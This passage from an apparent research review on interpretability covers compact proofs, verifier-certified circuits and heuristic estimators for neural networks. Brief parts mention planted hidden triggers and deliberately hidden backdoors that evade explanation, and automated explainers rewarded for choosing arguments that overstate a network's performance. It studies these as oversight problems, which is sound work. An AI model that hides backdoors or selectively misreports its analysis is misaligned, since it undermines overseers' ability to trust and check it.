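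The experiments that had supported the coset explanation turned out to be poor at distinguishing it from others. Stander and colleagues altered their trained networks in several ways and got the results they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets for a network to exploit, yet the results were similar:

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
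|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

A tight bound from a short proof is much harder to get with a wrong explanation, because the verifier compares the idealised network with the real weights. But such a bound supports the idealised network, not any particular description of it. Wu and colleagues also describe their circuit geometrically, as a plane that separates the matrix for "nothing moves" from all the others. That description would lead to the same bound, so the proof can't show which description is more illuminating.

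Training experiments provide another kind of evidence. Networks on this task usually memorise their examples long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), restricting S₅ networks to a 16-dimensional subspace cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 training steps to 150. A 4×4 matrix has 16 entries, so this result is consistent with a four-dimensional representation being important. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines mathematically whether networks learn the irreducible representations of any finite group. However, ρ-sets are built from representations, so results like these can't decide between the representation explanation and the newer one.

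### Comparing explanations when every bound is vacuous

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes another formal way to compare explanations, besides proofs. It scores them on faithfulness and complexity within a framework based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* stays closer to compact proofs but uses only part of the bound. The bound for its small language model is vacuous overall, though not within a single MLP layer. One of the error terms comes from treating each MLP neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. This term therefore measures how much the features interact, and researchers can compare it between two crosscoders even when neither gives a useful bound for the whole model.

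They can also train a crosscoder to make the term smaller. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. A penalty on interactions raised this to 80%, while the reconstruction error grew by about 20%. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in an ordinary crosscoder preserved 10% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction. With a crosscoder trained with a milder penalty, it preserved 63%. The features remained about as easy for a language model to describe.

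The penalised crosscoder is a better explanation by this measure because it leaves fewer interactions for a proof to bound. But a smaller error term guarantees nothing about the model unless the whole bound is useful, and the improvement in the MLP layers has not yet made it so.

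## Why worst-case errors defeat short proofs

Most compact proofs so far have loose bounds, and the crosscoder proof for a whole language model has a vacuous one. Gross and colleagues attribute much of this looseness to structureless noise, the small parts of a network's computation with no known pattern. Each part has little effect alone, and in practice they may have little effect together. But a short proof can't rule out that they all push toward the same wrong answer, so its bound has to cover that case.

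### Adding up small errors

Suppose that the part of a network we understand gives the right answer a lead of 20. The network also has 10,000 unexplained terms, each of which raises or lowers that lead by 0.01, and their signs change from input to input. If the signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The chance that they reduce the lead to zero is less than one in 10⁸⁶.

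A proof that uses only the size of the terms must allow for a total of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. This is five times the lead, so the proof can't certify the answer, even though the network is almost always right.

We could find the actual sum for any single input with 10,000 additions, but doing this for every input would be brute force. A proof that covers many inputs at once must allow for every combination of signs that might occur among them.

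The problem gets worse as networks grow, because the worst case increases in proportion to the number of terms, while the typical sum increases only in proportion to the square root of that number. With 160,000 terms, the typical sum would be 4 and the network would still almost always be right, but the proof would have to allow for a sum of 1,600.

The allowance covers the case where the signs all agree. If somebody had planted a hidden trigger that made them agree on one input in a million, the sum on that input would be 100, and the estimate of 1 would be badly wrong. The proof allows for this on every input, whether or not there is a trigger.

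### Errors that multiply

Errors can also multiply when one part of a network feeds into another. In the transformers that find the largest number in a list, replacing the finished QK table with its rank-one part loses very little. But that table is a product of four matrices. To avoid multiplying them out, Gross and colleagues also simplified each matrix separately and then tried to bound the product of the four remainders.

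In the network they examined most closely, this product changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. The limit that a proof can establish depends on how much multiplication it does first. Since a score rises by a known amount for each unit in the size of a number, we can convert each limit into the largest misjudgement of a number that it allows:

| How the proof limits the error | Limit | Equivalent misjudgement |
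|---|---|---|
| Multiply out everything | 1.85 | 0.3 units |
| Multiply out some of it, then apply the row-diff trick | 5.7 | 0.8 units |
| Multiply out everything, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.6 units |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 units |
| Row-diff trick applied repeatedly | 97 | 14 units |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,732 | 396 units |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Computing it takes only one pass through the entries, but the limit it gives here is nearly 1,500 times the true error. The numbers in the lists only go up to 63, so a possible misjudgement of 396 makes the guarantee trivial. The norm of the multiplied-out leftover is about 12, while the norms of the four separate matrices multiply to 1,932. The product is larger because it covers the case where each matrix sends its whole output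 in the direction that the next one amplifies most, which the real matrices don't do.

Of the methods that give a useful result, the repeated row-diff trick takes the least compute. It allows for an error of 14 units, and in about 40% of lists every smaller number is at least 14 below the largest. This is roughly consistent with the 31.6% accuracy that the method guarantees.

The noise has some structure. The entries of the leftover matrices look like draws from a normal distribution, but when the team replaced them with random draws, the largest difference within a row averaged only 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real value of 1.85. The errors are larger for large numbers, which the team suspects is because a large maximum usually has a wider gap below it, so noise does less harm there. Treating the entries as random would have underestimated the error by about 30%, while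 the best of the bounds that are quick to compute overestimates it by a factor of three.

With enough compute, we could multiply out the four matrices, but we can't do this for a stack of layers with nonlinear functions between them. Yip and colleagues point out that the product of any number of m × m matrices is a single matrix with m² entries, while k such matrices separated by ReLUs leave km² numbers to account for. A proof about a deep network usually has to carry an error bound from layer to layer instead.

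*Interactions between crosscoder features* does this with the rule

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 3 and every layer adds a new error of 1, the limit is 40 after four layers and 3,280 after eight.

Real errors seldom grow this fast. A large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that it typically leaves a vector's length unchanged, stretches the worst possible vector by a factor of about 2. For ten such matrices in a row, multiplying the worst cases gives a factor of 1,024, but the ten together stretch no vector by more than about 5. This is because the vector that one matrix stretches most comes out pointing in a direction that the next matrix stretches less.

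### The case against proofs for large networks

ARC argued in 2024 that this problem rules out provable guarantees for large networks. It reasoned that a proof must bound every interaction between a network's parts, including those incidental to the network's behaviour. Large networks have a great many incidental interactions, it said, and showing that they are harmless means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard.

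ARC uses an image network to illustrate why a proof must bound every interaction. In the network, a neuron that detects curves feeds into another curve detector in a later layer. The weights between the two neurons make it reasonable to conclude that the early one drives the late one. To prove it, we would also have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector", another neuron that cancels the signal, even though nobody has identified one.

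This is true of any sound proof, but it matters only if the total allowance is large compared with the network's lead. The cubic proof, for instance, loses very little by assuming the worst about position, because position has little effect. So ARC's conclusion requires the total allowance to grow faster than the leads as networks get larger. ARC cites Gross and colleagues' finding that the bounds loosen as the proofs get shorter. That is some evidence, but it comes from one architecture and one task, and the proofs are only the best that one team found.

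ARC's examples of how hard it is to prove a lack of structure include the digits of π, which seem to occur equally often, and the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which seem random. Another example is the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In each case a simple probabilistic argument gives a convincing answer, but mathematicians considered a proof out of reach.

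Some results that were out of reach in 2024 have since been proved. ProofAtlas, a platform on which AI agents look for proofs and formalise them in the proof assistant Lean, has a checked proof of Sendov's conjecture, a longstanding problem about polynomials. It also has a checked proof that at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 in the Collatz process within 10.46 ln(n) steps. The full Collatz conjecture remains open.

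The analogy is also imperfect. The claims about π and Collatz concern infinitely many cases, whereas a network that reads inputs of limited length has finitely many, so brute force would settle any question about it. It is unclear whether a much shorter proof exists. Hash functions are a closer comparison because they too are definite computations, but people design them to resist analysis, which nobody does with networks. A proof of accuracy also doesn't have to show that the noise has no pattern, only that it never adds up to more than the lead. Even a modest claim of this kind can take a lot of computation to prove, as in Gross's example of checking that 10,000 random-looking vectors are nearly at right angles to one another.

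There is little empirical evidence on how much of a large network is incidental. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model because their features are easier to label. For each layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they certified an upper limit on how far the stand-in could be from the original when somebody rewords a sentence. They also searched for rewordings that produced large discrepancies. Both the certified limits and the discrepancies they found were larger in later layers, which suggests that the stand-ins miss more of what those layers compute and that the limits don't grow only because the method is pessimistic.

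However, the part of a network's behavior that an explanation misses may still matter. When Yip and colleagues fitted the formula for their modular addition algorithm to the networks' logits, it accounted for 86% of the variation, while the formula for a rival algorithm accounted for 98%. The difference came from the weak second frequency in each unit, which helps with the hardest inputs. Before this was known, researchers could easily have dismissed that frequency as noise. Nobody knows how much of what remains unexplained in a large model is similarly useful.

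### Better bounds, more provable networks and weaker theorems

One reply to ARC is that cleverer relaxations could shrink the worst case. Suppose the 10,000 terms from the earlier example form a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, and an input can only reverse the signs of whole rows and columns. If the signs in the table are random, its largest singular value is about 0.2, so the total can't exceed about 0.2 × √100 × √100 = 20. This single calculation reduces the allowance from 100 to 20 for all 2²⁰⁰ combinations of reversals, without explaining any individual sign.

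That is a big improvement, but the allowance is still 20 times the typical sum and only just matches the lead. It also depends on knowing how inputs affect the signs. Better limits tend to take more computation. Gross and colleagues knew of no worst-case limit on the largest singular value that was both tighter than the Frobenius norm and took less computation to verify than a full decomposition. In this example the Frobenius norm gives 100 again.

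The existing proofs can probably be improved. Gross and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of the lists that their subcubic proofs count as failures because a smaller number is too close to the largest. The proof would use precomputed tables of how much harm each of those numbers could do, but they had not implemented it.

Another option is to train networks so that proofs about them are easier. Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned one of GPT-2's stand-ins with a penalty on the range of errors a verifier must allow for. The certified error fell by about 90%. The stand-in also became simpler, with about 14 active features on average, 81% fewer than before.

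But this training changed only the stand-in. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, the verifier could identify only two or three that were guaranteed to remain among the strongest after rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changes for 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word with a synonym. They suggest that developers could retrain parts of the language model to be more robust, but whether this can be done without making it less capable is an open question.

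We could also settle for weaker theorems. The Collatz result, for example, covers a fraction of the starting numbers instead of all of them. For networks, a weaker theorem might cover a single layer, as in the modular addition work, or a limited range of inputs. Such theorems are feasible to prove, but they may not establish what we wanted a proof for. The guaranteed safe AI programme, for instance, seeks formal guarantees for powerful systems, so it needs theorems about the behaviour of the whole system. ARC instead proposes heuristic explanations, which replace the worst-case allowance for error with a best estimate.

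### What AI theorem provers change

AI theorem provers greatly reduce the work of finding a proof strategy. So far, a person has had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* calls the key bottleneck to scaling compact proofs. An AI system could propose a program C, prove that C never overstates a network's accuracy, and try thousands of variations, compared with the 102 that Gross and colleagues tried. Ladner and Althoff have already used AI tools to formalise the mathematics behind their method in Lean.

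However, a search that takes less compute doesn't shorten the proof, because the record of running C is the same length whoever wrote C. A prover helps only if a shorter proof exists and nobody has found it. In the example with 10,000 terms, it might find the singular value argument, but it can't find a further pattern in the signs if there isn't one.

The proofs that AI systems find are not always short. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs. Simplification should be easier to automate for compact proofs than for most mathematics, because a computer can measure both a proof's length and its bound.

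An automated search for compact proofs might not teach us much about the network. Gross and colleagues remark that we couldn't expect one to reveal how attention rises with the size of a number, because their proofs didn't need that fact at that stage.

AI provers could help test ARC's argument. Gross and colleagues failed to shorten the OV circuit part of their proof, and we can't tell whether no short proof exists or they just didn't think of one. If a capable prover searched at length and also failed, it would become more likely that no short proof exists. If it succeeded, the limits people have run into so far would be weaker evidence about large networks.

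### What verifiers can now certify

Automatic verifiers have made progress on a different kind of guarantee. The goal of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) is to find circuits in image classifiers and prove that they match the original network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly accounts for its behaviour on some task.

The usual search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time by setting its output to a constant such as zero. The search keeps a removal if the outputs on some sample images stay within a tolerance δ of the original ones. Hadad and colleagues replace this check with a proof. They join the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a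 small region around each sample image.

The components in the table are neurons for the handwritten-digit dataset and convolutional filters (groups of neurons) for the other datasets. "Robust" means the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Average size, sampling | Robust, sampling | Average size, proof | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
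| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling takes less than a second, but most of the circuits it finds stop matching the network on some inputs very close to the images used to test them. The proved circuits are all robust and only slightly larger.

Hadad and colleagues also prove a guarantee that resembles pessimal ablation. They let the removed components take any combination of values that the network could produce in a region of inputs, instead of setting them to zero or their average. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits from the standard methods pass this test, depending on the dataset and the method. The circuits found by proof are about the same size, and for handwritten digits they are smaller.

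Proving both guarantees together can also keep the search from stopping too early. Suppose a circuit contains one useful component and two others that cancel each other out. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both, even though removing the pair would be safe. Hadad and colleagues show that under certain conditions on the two regions, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be safely removed.

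These guarantees show that a circuit agrees with the network, but they don't give a lower bound on accuracy. If the network misreads a traffic sign, a perfect circuit will misread it too. The guarantees also cover only small regions around chosen images, not the whole input distribution. Finding a small circuit doesn't make the proof short, because the verifier still has to analyse the full network alongside it. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are limited for state-of-the-art models.

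Language models are harder still. Ladner and Althoff verify GPT-2's stand-ins one layer at a time, because bounds on the possible values become too wide to be informative when propagated through many layers. They propose linking the layers by proving that the verifier's bounds on one block's outputs fall within the input range used to verify the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the input range they used is about five times too small for this.

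Compact proofs have not yet given a useful bound for a whole network of that depth either. The main attempt at more than a single layer is still the crosscoder proof, for a 33-million-parameter language model. The paper presenting that proof predicts that tightening the bound will generally require a longer proof.

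## Heuristic explanations: estimating where a proof would bound

In the example with 10,000 unexplained terms, the proof allowed for a total of 100 because nobody had ruled out that all the signs agree. In a heuristic explanation, we instead treat the signs as unrelated until somebody points out a relation, so we estimate a total around zero, give or take 1. ARC gives the digits of π as an example. If we treat them as random, the obvious estimate is that a tenth of them are zeros.

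Slides from a 2024 talk on compact proofs at the Topos Institute also list heuristic arguments as a possible fix for noise, along with fine-tuning and sampling.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. If we can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply them:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

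For uncertain quantities, the average of XY is likewise presumed to be the average of X times the average of Y.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln(x). If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/ln²(x). Adding this up over all numbers up to one million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

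But the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because the probability that neither number is divisible by 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but only 1/3 for x and x + 2. Making the same correction for every larger prime gives an estimate of roughly 8,250 pairs, about 32% above the original. The true number is 8,169.

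The same method can fail completely. For pairs of consecutive numbers, the first estimate is again about 6,250, but one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish error due to chance, as when a stretch of numbers happens to contain few primes, from error due to defeasibility, the possibility that we have overlooked a relation. The method's probabilities reflect only chance, so until we notice that one number in each pair is even, it gives a probability of 100% that there are infinitely many such pairs of primes.

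Heuristic estimates have a similarly mixed record on equations. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic estimate is that solutions are rare but infinite in number, and in 1988 mathematicians found one. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, the first estimate gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Several corrections lower this to between 1.4% and 2.3%, and there are no solutions. For a³ + b³ = c³, however, the method predicts a solution with certainty, and there are none. The method fails here because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, a relation that takes real mathematical work to find.

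Christiano and colleagues guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because they had no formal standard for telling a good heuristic argument from a spurious one. They proposed the heuristic estimator as a way to get such a standard.

### An estimator in place of a proof checker

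A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and either accepts the proof or doesn't. A heuristic estimator, G, takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments about it, and returns a number:

G(Y | π₁, π₂, …, πₘ)

Like a proof checker, G evaluates only the arguments it receives. But it always returns a best guess, even when it has no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because none of them has to be final. If Alice gives a reason to think Y is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, G has to account for both. If one of the arguments is a proof that Y lies between two numbers, G's estimate should also lie between them.

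*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Each argument is a calculation of one of the 20 digits. A digit we haven't calculated could be anything from 0 to 9, so we count it as 4.5.

| Latest digit calculated | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
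| None | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101: 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| √102: 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √103: 1 | 5 + 4 + 1 + 17 × 4.5 | 86.5 |
| √104: 9 | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 16 × 4.5 | 91 |
| All 20 | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + … + 0 + 2 + 1 | 78 |

The first estimate is 12 too high, which is about the error we would expect from 20 random digits. The first argument makes the estimate slightly worse. This isn't a fault in the estimator, because correct information can happen to move an estimate away from the true value. Proofs don't have this problem, since a new proof can only narrow the range of possible values or leave it unchanged.

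Each argument here changes only one term of the sum. Someone estimating by sampling would instead treat the digits seen so far as evidence about the others. Sampling meets the formal definition of a heuristic estimator, but Christiano and colleagues want estimators that work forward from the definition of a quantity, as a proof does. A thousand correct answers from a network are strong evidence that it works well, but they don't show why.

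### Carrying an estimate through a network

To estimate a network's average output, we can follow the same approach one operation at a time. Christiano and colleagues worked out rules for additions and multiplications. ReLU needs one more formula, but the idea is the same. Consider again the network

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Its true average output is 7/6, or about 1.1667.

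The simplest method is mean propagation, which replaces every quantity with its average. The inputs average 0.5, so the units receive 1 and 0. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the estimate is 1. This is too low because mean propagation applies ReLU only to the average of x₁ − x₂, which is zero. x₁ − x₂ is positive half of the time, and ReLU leaves those values unchanged, so the unit's average output is above zero.

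Covariance propagation also tracks how much each quantity varies and how pairs of quantities vary together. Each input has a variance of 1/12. Since they are unrelated, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have a variance of 1/6, or a standard deviation σ of about 0.408. We don't track the exact shape of their distributions, so we presume that they are normal (bell-shaped). For a normal quantity z with mean μ,

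average of max(0, z) = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. The first unit's average comes out at 1.001 and the second's at 0.163, for a total of 1.164.

The remaining error comes from the shape of the distributions. The difference between two uniform numbers has a triangular distribution, not a normal one. Cumulants describe such departures. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance or covariance, and the higher ones measure what those two leave out, so they are all zero for a normal distribution. Here the third is also zero, because the distributions are symmetric, but the fourth is −1/60 for both units. Correcting for it lowers the first unit's average by 0.001 and raises the second's by 0.004.

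| Quantities tracked | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means | 1.0000 |
| Means and covariances | 1.1638 |
| Means, covariances and fourth cumulants | 1.1669 |
| True value | 1.1667 |

By comparison, the automatic proof method described earlier shows only that the output, and therefore its average, lies between 0 and 3.

The estimate changes if we learn that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data we care about. Their covariance is then 1/12 instead of 0, so x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/12 = 0. The second unit now contributes nothing, and covariance propagation gives an average of 1.010, while the true average is exactly 1.

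Higher cumulants also capture relations among three or more quantities. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips, scored as +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Then XYZ is always 1. But any two of the three variables are independent, so their covariances are zero, and using only the means and covariances we would estimate the average of XYZ as 0. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is 1, which captures the relation that the covariances miss.

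A network with a million internal quantities has about half a trillion pairs and far more triples, so tracking them all is impractical. In cumulant propagation, an argument is a list of the combinations worth tracking, and the method presumes that every other cumulant is zero. Understanding the network can help a researcher choose which combinations to list.

### What a good estimator should satisfy

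In 2022 Christiano and colleagues set out six properties that a reasonable estimator should have:

- It estimates a known constant as that constant.
- Its estimate of X + Y is its estimate of X plus its estimate of Y, and doubling a quantity doubles the estimate.
- It respects proofs. Given a proof that X is never negative, it doesn't return a negative estimate.
- An irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
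- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument relates X to Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Cumulant propagation fails to respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we track a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. We don't track the one between X and Z, so the method sets it to zero. Its estimate of the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

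1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 0 = −1.2

which is impossible for a square. If X and Z are both closely tied to Y, they are probably tied to each other, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better guess for the missing covariance. It raises the estimate to 0.42. A repair of this kind is feasible for covariances, but the team knew of none for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential increase in computation. They could have replaced every negative estimate with zero, but that would throw away information and break the rule about sums.

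The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues adds another principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we already know that the next argument will probably raise our estimate, we should raise it now. The authors call one version of this iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. For a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ drawn from it,

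G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square root example, the calculation for √101 will move the estimate to between 85.5 and 94.5, depending on the digit. The ten possible estimates average 90, which is the current estimate.

A related property, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be unrelated to any estimate made from the same arguments or fewer. If our estimates of Y tended to be too low when our estimate of another quantity X was high, we could improve our estimates of Y by adding a fraction of the estimate for X.

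Both properties are hard to use in a search for an estimator because they concern G's estimates of its own output. A program could also satisfy iterated estimation by a trick, recognising expressions of that form and returning the required answer. The team therefore tried a more concrete requirement called accuracy, under which an estimator's errors must average to zero over a known collection of problems. This turned out to be too demanding. For products of related normal variables, they proved that computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They conjecture that other accurate estimators are no easier to compute. So the principle still has no satisfactory formal statement, and nobody knows whether an efficient estimator with all the desired properties exists.

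### An estimate for the network that finds the largest number

An estimator for one particular network can be built before there is a general theory. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) analysed a transformer of the same design as those in the first compact proofs, trained to find the largest of ten different numbers drawn from 64 possible values. Wu estimated its soft accuracy, which is the average probability it gives to the right answer. A network that gave the right answer a probability of 60% on every list would have a soft accuracy of 60% but an ordinary accuracy of 100%.

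The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the largest number, say 50, and the last number in the list. The rest are random numbers below 50, so the QK table gives the distribution of their attention scores.
2. Estimate how softmax divides the attention, treating the scores as independent. Then average over the possible last numbers.
3. Estimate the distribution of each answer's logit by adding the contributions of the largest number, the other numbers, the direct path and the position, again as if they were independent.
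4. Apply softmax to the logits to estimate the probability given to 50. Repeat for every possible largest number and take a weighted average.

Wu stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. With two bins, for example, one quantity might be stored as 1 and 3 and another as 0 and 4. If they are independent, their sum is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 7. Averaging the lower pair and the upper pair gives 2 and 6, and the calculation continues with those. With one bin, the method would be the same as mean propagation.

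According to ARC, the explanation very roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. For example, when a list contains 49 and its largest number is 50, the cubic proof combines the actual attention 49 gets with its actual output, while the subcubic proofs combine the worst case of each. Wu's estimate also separates attention from output, but combines them as if they were unrelated.

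This is wrong because, of all the smaller numbers, 49 gets the most attention, and its output favours the answer 49. Treating attention and output as unrelated makes it rarer for a single wrong answer to get a large boost, so we might expect the estimates to be somewhat too high.

Wu added random noise to every weight of the trained network to get 100 damaged versions, and measured the soft accuracy of each on 10,000 lists. The heuristic estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. For the undamaged network, the estimate was 99.992% and the true value was 99.990%. These accuracies are extremely close, but they correspond to an estimated failure rate of 8 in 100,000 and a true rate of 10 in 100,000.

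| | Cubic proof | Wu's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Four numbers, repeats allowed | Ten different numbers |
| Measure | Ordinary accuracy | Soft accuracy |
| Networks | 151, average result | One |
| True value | 99.92% | 99.990% |
| Result | At least 95.3% | About 99.992% |
| Growth in computation | v³k² | v²d + v² log k · b² log b |

In the last row, b is the number of bins. For lists of ten numbers, the cubic proof's average bound was 91.4%. The measures and the networks differ, so the gap between 95.3% and 99.992% is not a precise measure of how much requiring a proof lowers the result. But the estimate is clearly much closer to the true value than the bound from any of the compact proofs. Its computation grows about as slowly as that of the subcubic proofs, whose best bound for lists of ten was 67.4%. The estimate took about three seconds to run.

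Wu gave up the guarantee that a proof provides. The method overstated the soft accuracy of the damaged networks, and for safety, overestimating accuracy is worse than underestimating it.

Wu's estimate also doesn't improve on ordinary testing here. Running a network on 10,000 random lists takes a fraction of a second at the speed of the brute-force check by Gross and colleagues, and the typical error is at most half a percentage point. Wu's estimate is useful because it comes from the network's weights and partly explains why the network succeeds.

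### Estimates without guarantees

The most obvious objection to heuristic explanations is that they may be badly wrong without warning. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, fifteen billiard balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving in a random direction. The problem is to find the chance that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. An exact calculation has to track 60 numbers at once, the position and velocity of every ball. If we treat the balls as independent, we need to track only four, and we find that the chance is almost exactly 50%.

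The estimate is reasonable, but it is wrong about how quickly the small remaining bias towards the left disappears. There is a tiny chance that all the balls start by moving almost straight up and down the table, and so stay on the left for a long time. Eventually this possibility accounts for most of the bias, but the estimate leaves it out because it presumes independence. Safety researchers also most want to know about rare coincidences like this in a network.

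ARC replies that we can become confident in an estimate by searching thoroughly for structure, without allowing for all the structure that could exist. A proof may be too much to require even when the estimate is plainly sensible. Christiano and colleagues point out that the presumption of independence would give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which complex life evolves. To prove that an estimate based on this presumption is correct for a physical system, we would therefore have to show that life is unlikely to arise there.

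How reassuring this is depends on how reliably a search finds what matters. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found heuristic explanations for most well-studied numerical patterns, but some took a long time. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1, and the team believes that many decades passed before anyone recognised the heuristic reason. Somebody who plants a backdoor in a network may also hide it deliberately, making it harder to find. ARC expects that it would have to build the explanation while the network trains, partly to account for backdoors.

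Monitoring an explanation's assumptions may also be useful. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Mark Xu of ARC described a network that predicts the readings of two sensors. If both sensors malfunction at once in only one in a thousand training cases, an explanation can assume that this never happens and still account for nearly all of the network's behaviour. If a new prediction makes sense only when both sensors malfunction, the assumption has failed and the system can raise an alarm. However, Xu thought the most likely outcome of this plan was "that we just get nothing".

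### Selective arguments

Someone who chooses which arguments to present can steer an estimate without saying anything false. The 20 square root digits add up to 78. Nine of them are 5 or higher, and those nine add up to 60. An estimator given only those nine calculations produces an estimate of 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Given only the other eleven, whose digits add up to 18, it produces 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5.

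Wu and colleagues could safely keep whichever labels gave the highest bound for a group network, because a compact proof's bound holds however the labels were chosen. Choosing the highest of several heuristic estimates would tend to overstate the network's performance. This matters for automated interpretability, where the system that proposes the arguments might be rewarded for making a network look good.

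Christiano and colleagues raised this problem themselves and showed that some natural remedies fail. One of these is a debate in which one side argues for a high estimate and the other for a low one. If a third of the terms in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, the high side can reveal a +2 with each argument, while the low side can reveal only a −1 with an argument of the same length. The high side therefore has an advantage whatever the true value is. For certain infinite sums, such a debate drives the estimate to infinity although the true value is finite.

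They reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody chose the arguments to mislead. If somebody did, we also need to consider how they chose them, which the estimator can't do. The team thought the worst failures were limited to "poorly behaved" quantities such as those infinite sums, and acknowledged that the whole project would be in doubt if they were not. Wu defends the estimate for the transformer on more practical grounds, saying that the method has few adjustable parts and that its performance played no role in deciding how to modify it.

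### Unsettled rules for revision

There is also no general rule for combining arguments that disagree. Another example from Christiano and colleagues involves estimating the total weight of all round trips that visit every point in a set once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. One argument uses the links that leave each point, and another uses the links that arrive. The two estimates can be far apart and even have opposite signs.

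The team combined them by presuming independence again. For many collections of links, the combined estimate was better than either estimate alone, but when a few links had very large weights, it was much worse than the original estimate that ignored both arguments. The team found that the conditions on departures and arrivals aren't independent, because both fail if the same link is drawn twice in the hypothetical random draws used in the calculation. Correcting for this made the combined estimate typically much better than either one alone.

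ARC sees this episode as support for its approach. When an estimate fails, there should be an overlooked argument that explains the failure, and finding it repairs the estimate. An endless search could never refute that claim, but Christiano and colleagues made it more testable by predicting that a thorough investigation of an unexplained pattern would very likely succeed within months or perhaps years. The repair in this episode still relied on people to notice that something was wrong and judge which correction was reasonable. A program that does this for a large network needs explicit rules, which the 2024 work didn't find.

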